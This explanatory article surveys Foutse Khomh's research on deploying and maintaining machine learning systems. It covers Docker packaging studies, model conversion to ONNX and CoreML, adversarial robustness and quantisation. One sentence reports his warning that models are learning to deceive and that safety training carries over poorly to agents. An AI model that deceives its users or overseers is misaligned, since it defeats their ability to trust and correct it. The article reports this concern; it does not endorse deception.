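# Foutse Khomh's research on deploying and operating machine learning systems

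## Khomh's research programme and the life of a deployed model

Foutse Khomh is a professor of software engineering at Polytechnique Montréal. He studies how to build, deploy and maintain software that contains machine learning models, which are programs that derive their behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Much AI research concerns training, the stage that produces the model, but Khomh's group also works on the stages after it. Deployment means making a trained model's predictions available to people or other software, and inference means running the model on new input to get a prediction. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, refers to the practices and tools engineers use to deploy, monitor and update models.

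### Posts and programmes

Khomh first studied mathematics, at the University of Yaoundé I in Cameroon, and completed a doctorate at Université de Montréal in 2011, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *Vice-President, Office of Research and Innovation*. He began a four-year term in that office in January 2026. Mila, Quebec's AI institute, where he is an associate academic member, translates his French title, *directeur*, more literally in *Professor Foutse Khomh Appointed Director of Research and Innovation at Polytechnique Montréal*. Some biographies still list him as scientific co-director of IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, but IVADO has announced that Christopher Pal has taken over that role.

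Khomh leads the SWAT (SoftWare Analytics and Technologies) Lab and holds three research chairs. Polytechnique Montréal's page *Foutse Khomh* lists a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair on trustworthy intelligent software and an FRQ-IVADO chair on quality assurance for machine learning applications. The third is a Canada CIFAR AI Chair on trustworthy machine learning software, to which CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed him in 2021.

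According to Mila's page *Foutse Khomh*, he started and co-organised SEMLA, a symposium on software engineering for machine learning applications, and co-founded SE4AI, a training programme on developing, deploying and servicing AI-based software. He is also a principal investigator in the DEEL (dependable explainable learning) project and a co-founder of Confiance IA, a Quebec consortium for trustworthy AI.

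### His public views on dependable AI

Students and colleagues lead most of the group's papers, and the findings in those papers are based on their data. Khomh's own opinions appear in talks, press releases and newspaper pieces.

Khomh spoke most directly about deployment in the press release on his CIFAR chair (Polytechnique Montréal, 2021). He said that models "sometimes work very well in the research environment", but that before they go into production, someone has to make sure no bias or other defect will make them unreliable on new data. He also said that anyone seeking to certify AI in fields such as aeronautics must show a very thorough understanding of how the system works and be able to guarantee that it deserves trust. He added that much remained to be done.

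That standard is hard to reconcile with his description of the models themselves. In *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, the slides of a talk from 8 January, Khomh (2026) called current models hard to interpret and the popular methods for explaining their outputs unreliable, because the methods often disagree with each other and people can easily manipulate them. A model that nobody can explain well seems hard to certify. He gave part of an answer in an interview, Mila's *Fostering trust in AI systems*, where he said that models "will never be perfect" but that people who understand enough about how they work can still build a robust system around them. His group therefore evaluates software throughout its life, so that it can fix or replace a faulty model, and he wants evidence that each fix worked. This account leaves open how much understanding is "enough", which a certifying agency would need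 to settle.

In *Maintaining Intelligence*, a keynote at a software maintenance conference in October 2024, Khomh argued that the old methods of maintenance fall short because AI is inductive (it generalises from examples) and stochastic (its behaviour depends partly on chance). A maintainer can usually trace an ordinary program's wrong output to a line of code, but a model's wrong prediction may have no such source. In the 2026 slides, he accordingly divided a system's health into data health, model health and code health, all of which can change over time, and called automated quality control and monitoring tools essential.

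His most recent statements are broader. His essay in *La Presse* on 16 September 2026 was about engineering's role in bringing AI into the real world. Polytechnique Montréal's summary of it mentions reliability, safety, the handling of unforeseen events and AI systems' ability to recognise their own limits. Six days earlier, he had told TVA Nouvelles that AI systems remain under human control as long as people put the right oversight in place. That condition is important given his warnings in January that the language models behind AI agents are untrustworthy, that models are learning to deceive, and that safety training carries over poorly when a model works as an agent.

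### One model in service

In the same slides, Khomh follows a model through nine phases, a scheme taken from Han and colleagues. The first phase is setting up hardware and software libraries, and the last is prediction on new data. For an organisation that depends on the predictions, much of the work comes after that. One example, with invented figures, is a utility that wants to forecast a city's electricity demand for every hour of the next day.

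The pipeline starts with a script that checks the meter readings, temperatures and holiday calendar, which come from different sources. Before any training, the script tests whether every hour has exactly one reading and whether the values are plausible and in the right units. Clock changes alone cause trouble, since one day in spring has 23 hours and one in autumn has 25.

Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the demand that the meters recorded over, say, three years. The engineers hold back the most recent six months for testing. They don't pick test hours at random, because demand at three o'clock is a very good predictor of demand at four, and a random split would put the hours next to most test hours into the training data.

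When the engineers evaluate the model on those six months, its average error is 2% of demand. For comparison, they also test a crude rule that predicts the same demand as at that hour the week before, and its average error is 5%. The model is therefore worth having, and they store it in a model registry, a catalogue that keeps each version with its test score and a record of the data, code and libraries used to build it. If a new version performs badly, they can restore the previous one.

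In the serving stage, the engineers put the model into use. They may package it in a container, an isolated running copy of a program together with the software it depends on. Some platforms require them to convert the model into another format first. Every day at noon, the service fetches the latest readings and the weather forecast, prepares them the same way as the training data, and runs inference to produce 24 numbers. Grid operators use those numbers to decide which power stations to run.

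Monitoring begins at once. The utility tracks whether the forecast arrived on time, whether this week's inputs resemble the training data and, once the meter readings arrive, how large the error was. It learns the true demand within a day or so. A bank that predicts loan defaults may wait years to find out whether its predictions were right, and meanwhile it has to check the inputs for signs of trouble.

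The last part is a trigger for retraining the model on newer data. The utility might retrain whenever the average error over 14 days passes 3.5%. With a lower threshold, it would react to every heatwave and long weekend, while with a higher one, the operators might work from poor forecasts for weeks. The new model goes through the same evaluation and replaces the old one only if it performs better on recent data. Retraining also takes computing time, which is why SimReuse, a method from Khomh's group, includes a search for an earlier model that already suits the new data.

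### What the test score leaves out

The 2% error was a real result, and a model that failed the test would have been useless. Several things can still go wrong.

One is a mismatch between test and service. The engineers tested the model on temperatures that weather stations had measured, but in service it has to use forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, which are less accurate. The engineers can fix this by testing on archived weather forecasts. They can also bring the test closer to real conditions by running the new model alongside the old one for a month without acting on its output.

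Faults in the surrounding software are harder to see. Suppose the weather feed gets stuck and repeats yesterday's temperature. Every value is plausible, so the range checks pass, and the service returns 24 wrong numbers that look reasonable. Khomh gives a similar warning about development in his slides, where he says that most machine learning bugs are invisible. His example, which he credits to a Berkeley course, is a program with its labels out of order.

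An average can also hide large errors in the hours that matter most. Suppose the model's error is 12% during the four peak hours of the ten coldest evenings of the year, when the grid has the least spare capacity, and 2% at all other times. The annual average error is still only 2.05%, because those 40 hours are a tiny part of the year's 8,760.

The city also changes. As households buy electric cars and heat pumps, the relation between temperature and electricity demand in the training data stops holding. Researchers call this concept drift. Engineers cannot rule it out by testing the model on past data.

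### How the group gathers evidence

To find out how often such problems occur, and what helps, Khomh's group relies mainly on four methods.

Researchers who mine code repositories collect public projects from sites such as GitHub, filter out toy and abandoned projects, and examine the files, changes or reported issues. In *Data-access performance anti-patterns in data-intensive systems*, one of the papers that Mila lists, Muse and colleagues took issues from open-source projects that use non-relational databases, sorted them by root cause, and surveyed developers to check whether the problems seemed relevant to them. The group's study of Docker, a widely used container system, also draws on repositories. This method shows what developers did, regardless of what they might say in an interview. But companies keep most of their production code private, and a file seldom records why someone wrote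 it that way. Côté and colleagues planned to interview practitioners for *Quality issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* because they believed interviews were the best way to learn about that kind of experience.

Developers post questions on forums when they are stuck. Uddin and Khomh mined the largest of these forums, Stack Overflow, for opinions about programming interfaces in a 2021 paper that appears in CIFAR's *Foutse Khomh*. The group's study of deploying deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error, also uses forum posts. Researchers can use such posts to build a taxonomy of challenges, a hierarchy of problem types, and to estimate difficulty, for instance from the share of questions without an accepted answer. They cannot use them to measure how often a problem occurs, because a popular tool attracts more questions than an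 obscure one even if it works better, experts ask few questions, and a problem with one good answer online may never come up again. Developers now also ask AI assistants many of their questions, which leaves no public record.

A controlled experiment is the best of the four for showing cause. The researcher changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference, as the group did when it converted models between formats and compared them before and after. In another paper on Mila's list, Humeniuk and colleagues wanted better test scenarios for autonomous robots, so they had a trained agent supply part of the starting population for a search algorithm that evolves them. The search found better scenarios faster, both for an ant robot in a maze and for a lane-keeping system on a road. Someone would have to run the same experiment on a warehouse robot or a drone to know whether the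 agent helps there.

The group also builds and tests tools. Nikanjam, Ben Braiek, Morovati and Khomh developed NeuraLint, which checks deep learning programs without running them. It turns the program into a graph, applies a set of rules to the graph and lists suspected faults, such as an output layer that does not fit the error measure used in training. Khomh reports that it found 22 of 24 known bugs (91.7%) in 18 real programs, along with 18 further bugs that the developers had missed, and that it took about three seconds per program. The method works, but the percentage is imprecise because, with only 24 bugs, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 98%. It also does not measure how often NeuraLint raises false alarms. The rules draw on a taxonomy of common faults, so the tool may miss uncommon ones. It would not detect the stuck weather feed, because it reads only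 the program.

### Labelling by hand and Cohen's kappa

In mining studies, someone has to read several hundred posts or issues and decide what each one is about, and another reader might decide differently. To guard against this, two researchers usually label the same items separately, compare results and discuss their disagreements, sometimes with a third person to break ties.

Raw agreement exaggerates how well the two readers match, because they would agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

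kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two readers decide whether each of 100 posts is about a configuration problem.

| | Reader B: configuration | Reader B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: configuration | 25 | 5 |
| Reader A: other | 15 | 55 |

The two readers agree on 25 + 55 = 80 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Reader A labels 30% of the posts "configuration" and reader B labels 40%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "configuration" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the posts and "other" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which is "moderate" on a common scale, though the cut-offs are a convention.

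Rare labels show why the correction matters. Suppose each reader labels ten of the 100 posts as configuration problems, but they never choose the same post. They still agree on 80 posts, all of them "other". Chance agreement is now 0.82, so kappa falls to about −0.11. The 80% agreement hides the fact that the two readers have no shared idea of what a configuration problem is.

A high kappa shows that two people applied the categories consistently, but they may still have applied them wrongly, particularly if they wrote the definitions together or come from the same lab. Kappa will also be higher if they calculate it after discussing their disagreements rather than before.

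## Packaging machine learning projects in Docker containers

A program that works on its developer's laptop may fail on a server that has a different version of Python or lacks a library the program needs. Docker solves much of this problem by letting engineers pack a program and the software it needs into a Docker image, a stored package from which other machines can start containers.

### From Dockerfile to image

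An engineer writes the recipe for an image in a text file called a Dockerfile. For the electricity forecaster, it might look like this:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim
WORKDIR /service
COPY . .
RUN pip install -r libraries.txt
CMD ["python", "forecast.py"]
```

FROM names the base image, here a small Linux system that already includes Python. WORKDIR sets the folder for later steps. COPY puts the whole project folder into the image, and RUN executes a command during the build, here to install the libraries listed in `libraries.txt`. CMD sets the command Docker runs when someone starts a container.

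Docker reads the Dockerfile from top to bottom and builds the image in layers. Each layer records the files that one step added, changed or deleted, and it never changes afterwards, according to Docker's *Understanding the image layers*. The stacked layers form a complete file system. Images with the same base can share its layers.

Docker also caches finished layers so that the next build can reuse them. Docker's *Build cache invalidation* gives the rules. Docker uses a checksum to check whether the files copied by a COPY step have changed, but for an ordinary RUN step it compares only the text of the command. Once a step fails to match, Docker repeats that step and every later one, even if the later steps would produce the same result.

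In the Dockerfile above, this rule is expensive. Suppose the libraries take eight minutes to install, and the developer corrects a single comment in `forecast.py`. The COPY step no longer matches, so Docker copies the project again and then reinstalls every library, although the list of libraries is the same. The remedy is to copy the list first and the rest of the project last:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim
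WORKDIR /service
COPY libraries.txt .
RUN pip install -r libraries.txt
COPY . .
CMD ["python", "forecast.py"]
```

When `forecast.py` changes, Docker now repeats only the second COPY and the step after it, which takes about a second. It reinstalls the libraries only when the list changes. This saves more than two and a half hours a day for a developer who rebuilds 20 times. Docker's *Optimize cache usage in builds* recommends the same reordering for a JavaScript project.

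Docker's cache can lead two developers to build different images from the same Dockerfile. If the dependency list names a library without a version, a developer with a cached layer keeps the version installed at the first build, while a colleague with an empty cache gets the newest one.

### How 406 open-source projects use Docker

*Studying the Practices of Deploying Machine Learning Projects on Docker* (Openja, Majidi and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of packaging from Khomh's group. The researchers searched GitHub for projects that matched any of 14 terms, such as "deep-learning" and "autonomous-driving", and left out forks, which are copies of other projects. The search returned 30,139 repositories, of which 3,075 contained a Dockerfile. To select mature projects, they required at least 100 commits (saved sets of changes), one star, one fork and one release, which left 971. They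 then kept the 406 whose images they could find on Docker Hub, a public registry for storing and sharing images.

Three graduate students sorted the projects into six types and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Project type | Projects | Median Dockerfiles per project | Median files per image | Median deepest folder level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application systems | 170 (42%) | 2 | 62,660 | 16 |
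| MLOps and AIOps tools | 92 (23%) | 4 | 49,768 | 14 |
| Toolkits | 63 (16%) | 2 | 61,828 | 17 |
| Deep learning frameworks | 62 (15%) | 3 | 62,967 | 17 |
| Models | 13 (3%) | 1 | 51,943 | 17 |
| Documentation | 6 (1%) | 4 | 89,581 | 18 |

The paper's introduction gives the share of models as 13%, but the shares would then add up to 110%, so 13 is probably the number of projects, with a percent sign added by mistake. Application systems are programs that use a model to do something for an end user, such as recommending products. AIOps tools use AI to help run computer systems.

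To learn why the projects used Docker, the researchers looked at the Dockerfiles' names, locations and contents, and at the descriptions of the images. A Dockerfile in a folder called `e2e_tests`, for instance, probably serves end-to-end testing. They identified 21 purposes, many of which are not deployment, despite the paper's title. They grouped training, evaluating, exporting and storing models, as well as offering predictions to other programs, under model management. Other purposes included interactive notebooks for data scientists, monitoring, task scheduling, code-quality checks, user management and the distribution of tutorials.

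About 40% of the instructions in the Dockerfiles were RUN, which developers used mostly to install dependencies, handle files and build software. The most common base image was plain Ubuntu Linux, followed by CUDA (Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors) and Python. Openja and colleagues conclude that engineers use Docker mainly to move software between operating systems, hardware and language versions. That is plausible, but base images are weak evidence for it, because developers have to choose one whatever their reason for using Docker.

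The researchers also unpacked the latest image of each project. Python and C/C++ files were the most numerous, but compiled programs and libraries took up more space. The paper gives no typical size for a whole image. It lists a "configuration size" of about 11 MB, but this is the size of a text file that records settings such as the target hardware. That looks far too large for such a file, and the researchers may have meant kilobytes. For comparison, Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, lists an image for the Go programming language with a configuration of 2,165 bytes and compressed layers of about 64 MB.

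### Whether the images need more resources

Openja and colleagues use the number of files and the depth of the folders to infer that machine learning images need more resources to run. They did not measure memory use, processor time or speed.

Openja and colleagues compare their images with those in *Large-Scale Analysis of the Docker Hub Dataset*, for which Zhao, Tarasov and colleagues downloaded 355,319 images of all kinds in 2017 and found that most layers contain few files. A layer is only part of an image, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. The gap is still wide when whole images are compared. The median image in the 2017 data had 1,090 files, against 50,000 or more in the machine learning projects. Some of that gap may come from how the images were selected, because Openja and colleagues kept only mature projects, while the 2017 data include thousands of images with a single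 layer.

A large number of files can slow a system down. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Docker Images and Performance Implications for Container Storage Systems*, Zhao, Tarasov and colleagues (2020) warn that it puts pressure on storage both when Docker builds an image and when a container runs. The best test of this claim is in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, where Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) took 15 machine learning containers of between 4.5 and 15.1 GB, recorded which files each one opened while running its workload, and deleted the rest.

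The unused files made up as much as 80% of a container's size. Without them, one container was ready in 59 seconds instead of 216, mainly because it took less time to download. The researchers also timed three of the containers while they ran, and removing the files made practically no difference to their speed. One training job took 13 days with or without the extra files, and an image classifier answered in 1.1 seconds either way.

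The claim therefore holds for storage, bandwidth and waiting time at deployment, but there is little evidence that the extra files slow down the model itself. They would hardly affect the utility, which can start its forecaster once and leave it running for weeks, but they would delay a company every time it starts new containers to handle a surge in traffic.

### Size and build time by role

In *ML in a Box*, an independent team, Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026), measured what the 2022 study by Openja and colleagues had inferred. They also object that the earlier study counted every Dockerfile in a machine learning repository, including those for auxiliary parts such as databases and web pages. Of the 2,517 valid Dockerfiles they collected themselves, 524 (21%) had nothing to do with machine learning. A similar share in the 2022 study would distort its figures on instructions and base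 images, though not its count of project types.

Jebari and colleagues sorted the remaining 1,993 Dockerfiles, from 392 projects, by role. They set aside 190 templates, which aren't meant to be built without changes, and tried to build the other 1,803 on one workstation. Only 739 (41%) built successfully, and the sizes and times below come from those builds.

| Role | Dockerfiles, including failures | Median size | Median build time |
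|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 307 | 17.25 GB | 14.6 min |
| Sandbox for interactive work | 581 | 7.93 GB | 5.3 min |
| Infrastructure | 283 | 1.50 GB | 1.3 min |
| Inference | 632 | 1.72 GB | 1.0 min |
| All | 1,803 | 5.69 GB | 2.6 min |

The abstract gives an average image size of 10.27 GB and an average build time of 8.84 minutes, but very large training images raise both figures. The inference row is more relevant to deployment, and an image of 1.72 GB that builds in a minute is not a great burden. It is still much larger than the median of 94 MB that Zhao and colleagues found for Docker images in general. The 59% that failed to build might have changed these figures, since the failed training builds had typically produced almost 10 GB before they stopped.

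Base images accounted for only 16% to 21% of total image size. Switching to a slimmer version of Linux therefore saves little space, and engineers can save more by installing and copying less into the image.

### Rebuilds and wasted work

Jebari and colleagues then examined the history of the 939 training and inference Dockerfiles and found that 44.4% of commits triggered a rebuild, meaning that they changed the Dockerfile or a file it copies and so made the old image out of date. The researchers do not know whether anyone built a new one. The figure pools all commits, so busy projects have the most weight. For the median training Dockerfile, 19.5% of commits triggered a rebuild, and for the median inference Dockerfile, 10.4% did. More than nine in ten rebuilds came from changes to copied files such as code, data and settings, which is why the order of the steps in a Dockerfile matters so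 much.

Their most striking figure is that 71% of rebuild work is redundant. They estimated it from the text of the Dockerfiles, without timing any builds. Each step gets a weight: 1.0 for installing libraries, 0.6 for copying files, 0.4 for other commands and 0.2 for settings, with adjustments for the number of libraries and the size of the files. The share of work that Docker has to repeat is then

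repeated share = (weights from the first changed step to the end) / (weights of all steps)

Without the adjustments, an edit to `forecast.py` gives a repeated share of 1.8 / 2.0, or 90%, for the first Dockerfile above and 0.8 / 2.6, or 31%, for the reordered one. The method ranks the two correctly but gives a poor estimate of how much build time is repeated. If installing takes eight minutes and copying takes one second, the reordered version repeats less than 1% of the work, and even that is necessary because Docker has to copy the new code.

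The 71% also depends on which commits are sampled. In the team's separate sample of 2,990 commits, which gave large repositories less weight, the median share of repeated work was about 50%. It was about 70% for commits that changed libraries or other parts of the environment, and 30% for bug fixes. These results suggest that Docker often repeats a large part of a build, though it seems nobody has yet measured how many hours this takes.

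To find remedies, the researchers read 377 commits from 29 projects that already reused their caches well. They found 40 improvements of seven kinds:

- building separate images for ordinary processors and for GPUs (8 cases)
- loading datasets when the container starts instead of storing them in the image (7)
- downloading only the latest version of a library's source code, without its history (7)
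- loading the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, when the container starts (5)
- downloading a stable pre-trained model early in the Dockerfile, so that it stays in the cache (5)
- installing only the variant of a framework that fits the hardware (4)
- copying often-edited settings after the libraries (4)

The researchers inferred the benefits from the commits and do not report measurements from before and after each change. Most of the benefits are plausible given how the cache works. But when engineers keep the weights outside the image, the image no longer determines which model is running, so they have to record the model's version separately.

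### Public projects and production systems

Both studies cover only open-source projects, and a bank or a hospital may package its models quite differently. Openja and colleagues dropped 565 of their 971 mature projects because they found no matching image on Docker Hub, but some of those projects may well keep their images in other registries. Jebari and colleagues did not need published images, but they included only Python projects.

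A Dockerfile also does not show that a project runs in production. Developers may have written it for a test, a tutorial or a deployment that never happened. Even a published image may have few users. Zhao and colleagues found that half of the images on Docker Hub had fewer than 40 downloads.

### What a container fixes and what it leaves open

A stored image fixes most of the software environment, including the system libraries and the versions of Python and every installed package. The container still uses the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. An image also preserves mistakes, so if two of its libraries are incompatible, they will be incompatible in every container created from it. Developers who deploy deep reinforcement learning also complain about incompatible libraries.

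A Dockerfile determines much less of the software environment than an image does. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds of general software that had succeeded in 2023. Less than two years later, only 72% still worked. Of the 1,096 new images they could compare with the originals, only 70 had exactly the same package versions. Most of the differences were small updates, but a small update to a numerical library can change a model's prediction.

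Solarin applied a stricter test to 2,000 repositories by building each image twice and checking whether the two copies were bit-for-bit identical. About 56% of the repositories produced an image, and only 2.7% of those images were identical. Standardising timestamps allowed another 18.6% to pass. The test matters for security because anyone who can reproduce an image exactly can check that nobody has tampered with the published copy. It is less useful for judging whether a model will behave the same way, since an image can fail because of a different date in a log file.

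Engineers can reduce these differences by pinning versions, which means requesting a specific version of a library, such as 2.2.3, instead of the newest. Pinning is worthwhile but doesn't prevent every difference, because a pinned library may itself depend on others without fixed versions, and a base image can change while its name stays the same. Malka and colleagues found that a set of recommended practices, including pinning, together explained only 12% of the variation in how many package versions changed. Pinned software also misses security updates until someone changes the version number.

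It is safer to keep the image as well as the Dockerfile, and to store the image somewhere one controls. Malka and colleagues tried to retrieve 3,620 images from the registries where developers had stored them, and 2,079 were gone.

Even a perfectly preserved image doesn't determine which data the model is trained on. If the utility trains its forecaster on another year's meter readings, the same container will produce a different model. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models unless the engineers control the random numbers.

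Putting a model in a container does not improve its predictions. A forecasting model whose weather feed has stopped updating will make the same errors on every machine.

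## Moving a trained model to the platform where it will run

Engineers can deploy a model to a server in a container that includes a whole Python installation. A phone app or a small sensor usually has no room for that installation, so engineers often have to change the model itself to run it there.

A trained neural network consists of its weights and a graph of the operations that turn an input into a prediction. PyTorch and Keras, two popular training frameworks, represent the weights and graph differently. Model conversion translates them into a format that another platform can run. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format for many platforms, and developers often run ONNX files with ONNX Runtime. CoreML is Apple's format and software for running models on its devices.

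A shared format such as ONNX reduces the number of converters developers have to write. They would need 30 to connect five frameworks directly to six platforms, but only 11 to connect each framework and platform to ONNX.

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) describes how a typical ONNX converter works. The converter loads the model, sometimes by running it on a sample input and recording the operations. It then replaces each operation with an ONNX equivalent, simplifies the graph, writes the file and checks the result. Replacing operations is difficult because the formats have different ones. For instance, PyTorch finds the largest value in each row with one operation, but the converted model needs two.

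Recording a sample run can also cause trouble. In Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026), an engineer uses a sample of five moves to convert a model that plays Snake. The engineer has to mark the number of moves as variable, or the converter will fix it at five.

### The 2022 conversion experiment

Khomh's group tested how well conversion preserves a model. In *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models*, Openja, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) trained five networks ten times each in Keras and ten times each in PyTorch, then converted all 100 trained models to ONNX and CoreML. LeNet-5 recognised handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 and VGG-16 sorted small colour photos into ten classes. LSTM and GRU, two networks for sequences, classified film reviews as positive or negative.

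The table gives averages over the ten repetitions for the image networks. "Labels changed" is the share of test images that the original and converted models labelled differently.

| Network and framework | Original accuracy | ONNX accuracy | CoreML accuracy | Labels changed, ONNX | Labels changed, CoreML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, Keras | 99.85% | 99.85% | 99.85% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet-5, PyTorch | 98.90% | 98.90% | 98.90% | 0% | 0% |
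| ResNet-18, Keras | 85.99% | 85.99% | 86.01% | 0% | 0.70% |
| ResNet-18, PyTorch | 81.69% | 81.69% | 81.72% | 0% | 0.12% |
| VGG-16, Keras | 88.66% | 88.66% | 88.65% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, PyTorch | 81.40% | 81.40% | 81.40% | 0% | 0.37% |

The text networks kept their accuracy and all their labels in both formats. Conversion changed accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, so it looks harmless by that measure alone.

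The researchers also compared the raw numbers in each network's last layer. In ONNX, the average absolute error was at most about two millionths. In CoreML, it was just as small for the text networks but reached 0.16 for the Keras version of ResNet-18. Openja, Nikanjam and colleagues suspect that wrong scaling factors in some image operations caused the larger error, but they did not test this. They also report a relative error of 520,000 for the Keras version of VGG-16, although no labels changed. Relative error divides by the original output, so it becomes enormous when that output is close to zero.

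### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree. Suppose a model and its converted copy each label ten photos.

| Photos | 1 and 2 | 3 to 8 | 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | right | right | wrong |
| Converted model | wrong | right | right |

Both are 80% accurate, but they disagree on four photos out of ten. In general:

accuracy change = (errors fixed − errors introduced) / inputs

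disagreement = (errors fixed + errors introduced + wrong labels replaced by other wrong labels) / inputs

The Keras version of ResNet-18 shows the same effect on a small scale. Its test set has 10,000 photos, so about 70 received a different label in CoreML, but the number of correct labels rose by only about two.

How much this matters depends on the task. The utility's forecaster predicts an amount of electricity, and nobody would notice a change in the seventh decimal place. A classifier chooses one label, so a tiny change can alter its choice when two labels score almost equally.

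### Speed and size

| Network and framework | Seconds: original | ONNX | CoreML | Megabytes: original | ONNX | CoreML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, Keras | 0.057 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| LeNet-5, PyTorch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.073 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-18, Keras | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 89.8 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| ResNet-18, PyTorch | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
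| VGG-16, Keras | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| VGG-16, PyTorch | 371 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 515.3 | 515.2 | 515.2 |
| LSTM, Keras | 0.31 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 144.3 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| LSTM, PyTorch | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| GRU, Keras | 0.28 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 240.0 | 47.9 | 48.0 |
| GRU, PyTorch | 3.4 | 2.2 | 59 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 133.9 |

ONNX versions ran faster than the originals in eight of the ten cases and CoreML versions in four. Three of the six image networks ran faster in CoreML according to the paper's table, although its text describes CoreML as slower for them. Some averages are unreliable. VGG-16 in PyTorch averaged 371 seconds with a standard deviation of 1,020 seconds, which one run of almost an hour and nine of about 45 seconds would produce.

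The researchers timed the converted CoreML models on a MacBook Air with a dual-core Intel processor. According to Apple's documentation, CoreML gains speed by using the main processor, the graphics processor and the Neural Engine, a component for neural networks that Intel Macs lack. The timings are therefore a poor guide to how fast the models would run on an iPhone or a newer Mac. Apple has since introduced Core AI, which InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) describes as CoreML's official successor. Core AI runs only on Apple's own chips, so nobody could repeat the experiment with it on that laptop.

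Openja, Nikanjam and colleagues conclude that conversion makes models smaller, but this is true mainly of the Keras models. A Keras file can store values used only in training, which would explain why the original ResNet-18 and VGG-16 files were almost exactly twice as large as the converted ones, and the original LSTM file three times as large. The PyTorch files hardly shrank, and the GRU grew to 47 times its original size when converted to CoreML.

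After conversion, VGG-16 takes up 36 MB if it came from Keras and 515 MB if it came from PyTorch, so the two are almost certainly different networks. This makes the frameworks hard to compare, because differences between Keras and PyTorch in this study may be due to the networks rather than the frameworks.

### Adversarial robustness after conversion

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A model is robust around an input x, up to a distance d, if it gives the same label to x and to every input within d of x.

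To test this, the researchers picked 1,000 images that both the original and the converted model labelled correctly, and attacked the original in two ways. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the model's error:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The boundary attack starts with a heavily altered image that the model gets wrong, then shrinks the alteration while the model still gets it wrong. The researchers gave the resulting images to the converted models. An attacker who had a converted model could attack it directly, but the experiment did not test this.

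The attacks succeeded about as often on the ONNX versions as on the originals. Success rates also changed little for the CoreML versions of the PyTorch image networks. But for the Keras networks converted to CoreML, the success rate of the gradient method rose from 46% to 90% for LeNet-5 and from 43% to 89% for ResNet-18. Openja, Nikanjam and colleagues conclude that some CoreML models are very vulnerable.

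Those numbers are suspicious, because a model that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time. The converted networks could label ordinary images, so perhaps the altered images reached them in the wrong format, for example with pixel values on a different scale. Sending unaltered images through the same steps would test this. Until someone does that, the jump is weak evidence that conversion to CoreML makes a model easier to attack. The researchers had already left VGG-16 out of this part because a problem in the experiment made its results unreliable.

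To attack the text networks, the researchers replaced words in film reviews. The attacks succeeded about as often after conversion, but the original and converted models again disagreed on individual reviews. The PyTorch GRU labelled 36% of the altered reviews differently from its ONNX version and 38% differently from its CoreML version.

### Newer evidence on converters

The 2022 study used well-known networks, which tend to convert well. Jajal and colleagues compared models before and after conversion to ONNX and found wrong behaviour in 20 of 1,605 real models (1%), compared with 9% of artificial models they had generated to test unusual combinations of operations. They also read 200 resolved reports of converter failures. In 56% the converter crashed, and in 33% it produced a model that behaved wrongly. The second kind of failure is more serious because it is less obvious than a crash,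 so the faulty model may go into service.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) supports the reassuring result for ONNX. Rane converted five public models with four current tools and compared each converted model's labels with those of the PyTorch original. All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision preserved every label. Rane could not run CoreML models, so the comparison doesn't cover them.

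Engineers often also quantise the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. With 8-bit integers and a step size s, the converter replaces a number x with the integer round(x / s). If s is 0.00787, 0.3000 becomes 38, which stands for 0.2991. Small errors like this add up across millions of weights.

Rane found that an 8-bit version of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, changed 4.07% of the original model's labels, though accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. The 8-bit version fixed 102 errors and introduced 114. In a typical case from another converter, the original model gave a photo a probability of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and the 8-bit version ranked cocker spaniel higher. On two smaller networks, quantisation reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 84 points.

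A model's results and speed can also depend on the chip. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same ONNX file on several processors. At full precision, the results matched across processors on all 1,000 images. With the 8-bit model, they matched on only 958 to 965 whenever the processors used different code for integer arithmetic. The 8-bit model was 2.1 times as fast as the full-precision model on one processor and 1.76 times slower on another. On a Qualcomm chip, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 without an error message.

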